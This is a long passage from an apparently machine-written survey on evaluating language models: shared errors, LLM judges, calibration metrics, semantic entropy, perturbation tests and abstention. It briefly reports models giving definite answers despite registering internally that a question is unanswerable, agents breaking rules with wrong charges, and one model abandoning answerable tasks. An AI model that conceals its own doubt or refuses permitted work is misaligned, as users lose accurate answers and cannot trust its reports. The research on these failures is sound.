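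Counting how often two models agree would not show whether they make similar mistakes, because two models with 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80% of the questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They also describe a measure by Goel and colleagues, from the same year, that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

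Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would also converge on them. Wrong answer keys also raise agreement. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 10% of the questions, and on 3% the key is wrong and both gave the true answer. If they choose at random among three wrong options on the other 7%, they will still agree on 53% of their "errors". If two better models are both marked wrong on only 5%, including the same 3%, they will agree on 73%. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the overlap, and some of its rise with accuracy. They can't explain the most extreme cases, such as a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to about 22% of all questions.

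Shared errors matter most when one model grades another without an answer key. Suppose a judge would get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a weaker model gets 600 right, including 570 of the judge's 800. Both are wrong on 170. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept 102 wrong answers and reject 30 right ones. The weaker model will score 67% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low.

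Voting can't correct errors that most models share. If 15 models with 75% accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes doesn't show which one.

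Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, that share is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of the false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of those claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 6.3%. Making the checker more accurate can therefore help more than making its errors less correlated with the other model's.

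Experiments with 15 open-weight models suggest that a checker from another company gives little protection by itself. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly.

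Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "12 is less than 15" and "12 is more than 15". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

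Error labels have the same weakness. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also received the faulty prompt. Its labels agreed with Claude's at a kappa of 0.33, but its kappa with either group of people was at most 0.09. Agreement between two annotator models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right, even when the models come from different companies. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error for each pairing of judge and model. The equivalent for error labels is to have people label a sample without seeing the models' labels.

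## Measuring whether a model's confidence tracks its errors

Sorting errors requires an answer key, or at least a reader who can tell right from wrong. People using a model for real work usually have neither, so they need a signal from the model about which answers to check. The usual signal is a confidence value from 0 to 1 for each answer. A benchmark can test this signal because its answer key shows which answers were right.

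### Five ways to get a confidence value

The main methods differ in the access they need and in what they cost.

| Method | Access needed | Cost beyond one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the output text | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra words, or one short extra request |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several more answers |
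| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simpler version | Several more answers, plus comparisons of their meaning |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Collecting graded answers and training once, then almost none |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score lower because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually average the logarithms of the probabilities, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each version gets a lower probability even though both name the same city.

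Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any model and takes little computation. However, the percentage may depend more on the prompt and on a way of speaking learned in training than on the chance of being right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a more elaborate prompt that asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each. The model can assign some probability to "none of the above", and the total must be 1, which makes it harder to give every answer a high probability.

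Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If eight of ten runs give the same number, the confidence is 0.8. A variant in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) weights each answer by its stated confidence. Counting matches is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options but not for sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

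Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Calculate the share *p*ₖ of the answers in each group *k*.
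4. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

One question asks for the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. If six of ten answers gave the right variant and four gave the wrong one, the entropy of the answers would be 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed. Higher entropy means lower confidence, and entropy can exceed 1, so evaluators have to convert it to a confidence score between 0 and 1 before they can measure calibration.

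The original version weights the groups by token probabilities, but counting answers works about as well. The comparisons add computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that their number grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers that all differ need 45 comparisons, each in both directions. The grouping can also be wrong. In one case, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date. The procedure put these compatible answers in separate groups and reported high entropy.

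Evaluators can also train a probe, a classifier like the ones Gorbett and colleagues used, to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. This requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced a probe that instead predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. It needs no answer key, and once trained, it needs no repeated sampling. Any trained probe may perform worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a correctness probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its performance fell.

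### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. If bin *b* holds *n*_b answers,

ECE = Σ (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the version used for Humanity's Last Exam, squares the gaps before averaging:

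RMS = √(Σ (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²).

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does. If 90 answers are in bins with a gap of 5 percentage points and 10 are in a bin with a gap of 60, ECE is 0.11 and RMS error is 0.20. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly, even when papers call both "calibration error".

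The Brier score needs no bins. If *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)².

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. Then

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) ÷ all pairs.

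A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A always gives 80% confidence. Model B gives 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.178 |
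| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B's ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, because its confidence is 40 points too low on its right answers and 50 points too high on its wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.178.

Evaluators need to report both calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error alone favours model A, even though its confidence cannot identify any of its mistakes. AUROC alone favours model B, but doesn't show users that all its answers at 60% confidence are correct. Model B is also easier to fix. A user with some graded answers can learn to read 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%, which reduces both its calibration error and its Brier score to zero. Reinterpreting the confidence values this way can't help model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

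The Brier score reflects both properties, but it doesn't show how well a model does on each. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score splits into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on accuracy. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and model B scores 0.178 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.178. Model B's reward is the largest possible, but its penalty is slightly larger, so its score is worse.

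### How these measures can mislead

Calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. With four bins, each 25 points wide, all of model B's answers fall into the bin from 50 to 75%. Their average confidence is 58% and their accuracy is 80%, so the ECE drops from 0.42 to 0.22 although the model hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers, can change which method looks best.

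Small samples make well-calibrated models look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its 100 answers are spread evenly over ten confidence bins. With only ten answers in each bin, the bin's accuracy will usually differ from its average confidence by several percentage points by chance. The ECE formula ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out. The model's ECE is therefore about 0.10 on average with 100 answers, and about 0.03 with 1,000.

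For AUROC, the number of errors matters as much as the number of questions. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, each of its five errors accounts for a fifth of the score, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest lowers the AUROC by 0.2. This is a problem for strong models on ordinary benchmarks, because they make few errors.

Tied confidence scores also affect AUROC, and they are common because models often repeat round numbers such as 95%. The AUROC formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents gives no credit for ties, so model A would score 0 instead of 0.5. If their program follows the printed formula, it understates discrimination for models that often repeat the same confidence score.

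Differences in accuracy cause the most misreading of calibration scores. A model that always gives 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.45 when it gets half the questions right, 0.15 when it gets 80% right and 0 when it gets 95% right. Its calibration seems to improve greatly even though its stated confidence never changes. The Brier score has the same weakness. A model whose constant confidence equals its accuracy scores 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. Evaluators should therefore report this constant-confidence score next to the model's actual score, so that readers can see how much the model's own confidence values improve on it.

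AUROC doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, but it depends on the mix of questions. If half a test is simple addition and half is research-level physics, a model can get a high AUROC by giving high confidence to all the addition answers and low confidence to all the physics answers. That won't help a physicist who wants to know which physics answers to trust. Evaluators can check for this by calculating AUROC within each subject as well as overall.

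### Comparing the methods

In 2024 results from Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy looked clearly better than three alternatives. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model. The alternatives, which were entropy over exact wordings, a correctness probe, and the probability that the model assigned to its own answer being true, scored between 0.687 and 0.698. The models were early ones, such as Llama 2, and none had more than 70 billion parameters.

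Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. They tested four models from 2025: two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, and methods that needed repeated answers normally used five. The table gives averages over the three datasets with open-ended questions.

| Method | Runs per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
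| Stated percentage | One | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | One | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Stated percentage, averaged over runs | Several | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Candidate probabilities, averaged over runs | Several | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| DiNCo (agreement combined with stated confidence in rival answers) | Several | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| SteerConf (stated confidence under prompts that urge more or less caution) | Several | 0.83 | 0.16 |

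Repeating the question and averaging the stated confidence gave better results than stated confidence or semantic entropy alone. The single-run prompt with several candidates is the most efficient option, since it roughly matched semantic entropy without repeated sampling. For semantic entropy, the ECE column is less reliable than the AUROC column because ECE depends on how the evaluator converts entropy into confidence.

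No method was best in every case. For GPT-5-mini, the single-run candidate prompt had an average AUROC of 0.82 and semantic entropy 0.72, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.78 against 0.75. Some of these differences are probably noise. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about text passages, GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the answers right, so each AUROC there depends on roughly 25 errors. Wang and Zhang also note that the stronger models' lower calibration errors may mostly reflect their higher accuracy.

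GPT-5-mini's result with SteerConf on CoQA is a real example of the difference between models A and B. The model was right 96% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.78, but its ECE was 0.44. Wang and Zhang attribute this to systematic underconfidence caused by the prompts urging caution.

Question format matters too. On TruthfulQA, run as a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.69. The best method, which scored 0.86, had the model write an explanation for every option and then compare them. An evaluator with a new model should therefore try two or three of the methods that need less compute on a few hundred graded questions before choosing one. A ranking based on 2025 models is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but the best method may be different for the leading models of late 2026.

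### When repeated answers agree on the same mistake

Semantic entropy and simple agreement can flag a wrong answer only if the model's answers vary from run to run. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the mistake can't be distinguished from a consistent correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and said it does not help with consistent ones, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

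Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much this matters by testing four small models on three question-answering datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (biomedicine). They also trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct. The next table gives the AUROC of each method on TriviaQA.

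| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy was the better method for two of the four models and had the higher average, so these results don't show that probes should replace it. For Qwen, however, many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so entropy couldn't rank them. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

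An AUROC of 0.844 does not show this, because most of the pairs it counts involve answers with different entropies. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers will accept all 60, so 20% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit with Ministral on BioASQ. Using entropy alone, they could not get the error rate among accepted answers below 15% without withholding nearly all answers.

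Phillips and colleagues then combined the two signals, semantic entropy and the probe, using a simple formula fitted to graded answers. On average across the four models, the combination separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy alone on all three datasets. In most cases it also kept the error rate among accepted answers closer to the chosen target. The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where adding the probe did not reliably do this. The researchers suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

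The gains make sense, because the two signals were only moderately correlated, but the gains may not carry over to a new subject. The probe reads the model's activations on the question, before the model answers, so it may partly learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. That would help much more within one dataset than on another, which fits the drop Farquhar and colleagues saw with their own probe. The largest model also had only 8 billion parameters, and all the answers were short.

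Larger models could have the same problem. On Humanity's First Exam, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from a few prompts that it failed again and again. If it also gave the same wrong answer each time, repeated sampling would reveal almost none of these errors.

### Princeton's study of agent reliability

Running an agent through a whole task many times is expensive, and most leading models don't expose their activations, so Rabanser and colleagues relied on stated confidence in their study of agent reliability. After each task, they gave the agent the full record of its work, reminded it to consider errors, ambiguities and how well it had checked the result, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

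The latest version of the study appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It corrects the preprint's formula for consistency and covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times each. The study describes the results with twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What its metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
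| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost the same | Outcomes varied, and agents chose similar actions in different orders |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of the instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats, but uneven for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | ECE, AUROC and Brier score of the stated confidence | Calibration improved, but discrimination did not do so reliably |
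| Safety (2) | How often agents broke a rule, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Over two years of model releases, overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets the same consistency score for that task as one that succeeds in all five.

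Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Some of this may follow from higher accuracy, since a model that always gives 95% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 95%. But Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so for at least one developer's models, stated confidence has changed as well as accuracy.

Discrimination stagnated or worsened on GAIA but generally improved on τ-bench, though from a very low level. For most models on τ-bench, withholding the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than withholding answers at random would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench trend is weak evidence because, with 26 tasks, an agent that usually succeeds has only a handful of failed tasks to rank. The GAIA result is based on more tasks. *Key Findings*, Princeton's online summary for the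 Holistic Agent Leaderboard, suggests that developers are not yet optimising for discrimination, which is plausible but untested.

The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, though it couldn't identify its failures in either case. It is therefore better to look at the separate calibration and AUROC results.

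Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handled tool faults well but remained sensitive to rewording. The two tests differed in severity. The test program triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, the program itself then retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the program worked that way, only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, reached the agent.

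The rewordings, in contrast, affected the whole task. GPT-4o wrote them to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and small mistakes. The protocol describes removing very short versions but doesn't mention a human check that the rest kept their meaning, so some drops may come from lost information. Differences between models on the same rewordings are better evidence that sensitivity to wording still varies widely. The study gives much weaker evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

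An agent can also state its confidence after each step, but good calibration at every step doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that depends on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly gives 50% for each. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

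In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long tasks, so agents' calibration has to be measured separately early and late in a task.

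## How confidence behaves on adversarial questions

When altering questions makes a model wrong more often, the model's confidence may or may not fall too. If it falls on the new mistakes, a reviewer can catch most of them by checking the low-confidence answers. The model's confidence on ordinary questions doesn't show whether it will fall on altered ones, so the evaluator has to measure it on the same questions before and after the alteration.

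### The paired confidence test

The test adds confidence to the paired comparison of accuracy.

1. Ask each question in its original and altered versions, with the same request for confidence. Record the answer, whether it is right, and the confidence.
2. Ask the original questions again, to see how much accuracy and confidence vary between runs.
3. Sort the questions into four groups: right both times, turned wrong, turned right, and wrong both times. Compare the change in confidence between groups.
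4. Compare the error rate among high-confidence answers before and after the alteration.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar design for models that decide without reasoning first. It adds typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words but never to negations such as "not", because a typo in one could change the correct answer.

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions, first in their original form and then in an altered, adversarial form, and counts confidence of 90% or more as high. On the originals, 170 answers have high confidence and 5 of those are wrong (2.9%). On the altered versions, 165 have high confidence and 25 of those are wrong (15.2%). The number of high-confidence answers barely changes, but each is about five times as likely to be wrong. The error rate rises by 12 points, plus or minus 6 if the evaluator treats the two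 sets of answers as separate samples, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The next table completes this example and adds two other ways the confidence could have behaved. In all three cases, the model gets 20 of the original questions and 40 of the altered ones wrong.

| | High-confidence answers | Wrong among them | Low-confidence answers | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 170 | 5 (3%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
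| Altered: confidence stays put | 165 | 25 (15%) | 35 | 15 (43%) |
| Altered: confidence falls with accuracy | 145 | 4 (3%) | 55 | 36 (65%) |
| Altered: confidence falls everywhere | 60 | 9 (15%) | 140 | 31 (22%) |

If confidence falls with accuracy, a person who checks the low-confidence answers reads 55 and finds 36 of the 40 errors. If confidence stays the same, they read 35 and find only 15 errors. If confidence falls on all questions, they read 140 answers, most of which are right, and find 31 errors.

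Average confidence goes down both when confidence falls in line with accuracy and when it falls on all questions, so the evaluator has to compare the groups in step 3 to tell the two apart. Faulty answer keys can also make it look as if confidence hasn't changed.

### Small changes and large ones

Calibration may not carry over to changed data, and the classic evidence for this comes from image and text classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of estimating confidence on photographs damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the damage increased.

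Temperature scaling fits a single number on familiar data and uses it to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It kept calibration error low when the inputs were slightly damaged, but the error rose considerably as the damage got worse. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained copies of a model, were the most robust, and five copies gave most of the benefit. Results were similar on text, where only the ensembles were consistently less certain about newsgroup posts on topics missing from the training data.

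Small edits damage the calibration of language models much less. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added keyboard typos. They made one lightly altered version and one more heavily altered version of each of 4,200 questions. They tested six open models, measuring confidence from the probabilities the models gave the answer options. The heavier version, which altered 5 to 10% of the words, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points and changed calibration error by less than one point.

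Temperature scaling fitted to the original questions also worked on the altered ones. This is consistent with the 2019 results, where the method failed only as the changes grew. For some of these models, typos were a minor problem compared with their existing calibration error. Gemma-3-4B had a calibration error of 24% on the original questions.

Deliberately misleading content has a far larger effect. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions on web pages without reasoning first. Calibration error was below 4% on clean pages in all four configurations, but with one kind of misleading content on the page, accuracy was 36.6% and average confidence was 76%. Many wrong actions had such high confidence that raising the confidence cutoff did not reliably remove them.

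Confidence fell with accuracy in an experiment on causal reasoning. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names in causal questions with placeholders ("smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂) and left the numbers and logic unchanged. On questions about the effects of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Answers that turned wrong lost two to five times as much confidence as answers that stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the losses were 13.5 and 2.5 points.

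Yu and Zhou conclude that the models were uncertain when they gave these wrong answers, and that random noise would have lowered confidence evenly. But these were yes/no questions, and confidence was the probability of the more likely answer. A model can switch from yes to no only if the probability of yes drops below 50%, so a switched answer will often have low confidence even if the alteration moves the probabilities at random. One way to check this is to look at the answers that turned from wrong to right. If they lost just as much confidence, the loss came from switching rather than from being wrong.

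Confidence on the original question can also help predict which alterations will cause errors. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions with six published rewrites of each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly and then got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong. For each original, the researchers measured the margin between the correct option's score and the runner-up's. This margin alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which rewrites the model would get wrong. An evaluator with access to these scores can therefore look for fragile answers among those with small margins before writing any alterations.

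### When harmless rewording moves confidence

A paired test can mislead if confidence depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Kim and Kang (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026) gave five open models an answer to each question and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, replacing one correct form with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points on average, roughly twice the gap of about 6 points between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

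Token probabilities were even less stable. The average score for the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Changing the prompt also changed which answers ranked highest, so rescaling the scores would not have corrected the problem. If an evaluator uses one prompt for the original questions and another for the altered ones, the prompts alone could produce a large change in confidence.

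Rewording the instructions has much less effect on stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of getting a confidence value from 11 models, using ten wordings of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two of the datasets, stated confidence typically varied by only 1 or 2 points between wordings when the meaning of the answer stayed the same.

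Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did, which makes this stability less reassuring. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers with different meanings. After allowing for ordinary variation, confidence differed by about 3 points on one dataset and 7 on the other, although usually at most one of the answers could be right. A model that states 90% confidence whatever it is asked would pass any test of whether confidence is robust to rewording, so the evaluator also has to check that confidence changes when it should.

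*Look It Up* (2025) asked two larger commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, for their confidence on 100 queries, using two wordings of the request. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.84 to 0.88, which suggests that the models ranked their answers in a similar order both times. It doesn't show that their confidence levels were stable, because the correlation would be just as high if one wording had lowered every value by 10 points.

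Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models gave an answer and then faced several rounds of persuasion to abandon it. When they also had to rate their confidence, they were persuaded more easily in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, though the effect varied greatly between models. Confidence declined over several rounds before an answer changed, and answers that began with lower confidence were more likely to change. An evaluator should therefore measure accuracy with the confidence request included, or ask for confidence only after the model has committed to an answer.

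None of these experiments reworded the question while tracking the model's stated confidence in an unchanged answer. Yu and colleagues altered the questions, but they measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. It is still unclear how much a harmless change to a question affects the confidence percentage a model states.

### Questions that have no answer

When an altered question has no correct answer, the evaluator can count how often the model declines to answer or points out the problem, instead of measuring its confidence.

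*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total, and tested 20 models. Some questions have missing information, false premises or no known answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For three maths and science datasets, the researchers copied answerable questions and deleted the background information from the copies, which allows a paired comparison. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

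Larger models were not noticeably better at abstaining. Average performance hardly changed between the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two models trained for step-by-step reasoning than in the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning model s1.1 had become more accurate.

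Letting s1.1 reason for longer also raised its accuracy, while abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards definite answers. This is plausible because abstention also fell in another model after a training stage that rewarded checkable correct answers. But the 24% comes from only two pairs of models, so it is not a reliable estimate for reasoning models in general.

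The models' reasoning often contained doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that models can detect when a question is unanswerable but don't report it in their answers. This would also explain why Kirichenko and colleagues could get models to abstain more often with a system prompt that described when not to answer.

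At least one study has partly replicated the result on reasoning with 2026 models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 images paired with instructions for a robot. The best of the leading models it compared abstained in only 39% of cases. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort reduced abstention, while model size made little difference.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on paired versions of multiple-choice questions, one with the correct option and one with another wrong option in its place. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention rates already ranged from 0% to 63% across models when the correct option was present, so they depended much more on the model than on whether the question had an answer. The increase was statistically clear only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about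 11 points each. Astra had abstained on 63% of the original questions, so most of its abstentions were unrelated to the missing answer.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents analysed satellite images and could reply that the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often four of them gave that reply.

| Model | Evidence really was insufficient | Answerable recognition questions |
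|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4% of runs |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 5% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 39% of runs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0% of runs |

GPT-6 Astra looks like the best of the four on the unanswerable questions alone, but it also gave up on many answerable ones, usually after about two tool calls and mostly without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained almost only when they should have, so not every leading model still shows the failure found in 2025. These agents could search for evidence and find none, and noticing that may be easier than recognising a gap in their own knowledge. With only 36 unanswerable runs, small differences between the models mean little.

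### Increasing the severity step by step

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested ordinary alterations and unanswerable questions together. It expanded the 100 GSM8K questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 altered ones. Six families of alteration, including paraphrases, typos and conflicting instructions, keep the answer the same and have five levels of severity. For most families, a program set the level by measuring how much of the text had changed. A seventh family makes the question unanswerable in five ways.

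For each family, Golsefid reports the mildest level at which a model's accuracy falls below a threshold of 80% of its accuracy on the original questions. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never fell below the threshold on paraphrases, typos, formatting changes or additional text, but both did at the highest level of conflicting instructions. GPT-4o-mini fell below it at the mildest level of irrelevant context. The next table shows how often the four models refused or flagged the unanswerable questions.

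| Why the question has no answer | Refused or flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95 |
| The evidence is fabricated | 78–90 |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74 |
| The question refers to something that doesn't exist | 33–67 |
| The premise is impossible | 7–8 for three models, 47 for Phi-4-mini |

In the clips problem, an impossible premise might be that Natalia has 30 friends and sold clips to 48 of them. Given such premises, three of the models almost always calculated an answer, and one of these was o4-mini, the most accurate on ordinary questions. Phi-4-mini, the least accurate, pointed out the impossibility far more often. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have made such responses less likely, but the models still pointed out when information was missing. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and was also one of the models tested, and nobody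 compared its judgements with human ones.

Overall accuracy dropped sharply at level 5, which includes the impossible premises. These are a different kind of question rather than a stronger version of the same change, so the drop does not show that models tolerate alterations up to a breaking point. Golsefid recorded answers and refusals but not confidence. Asking models for their confidence at every level would show whether it starts to fall before accuracy does and could therefore serve as an early warning.

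### Whether agents notice that something is wrong

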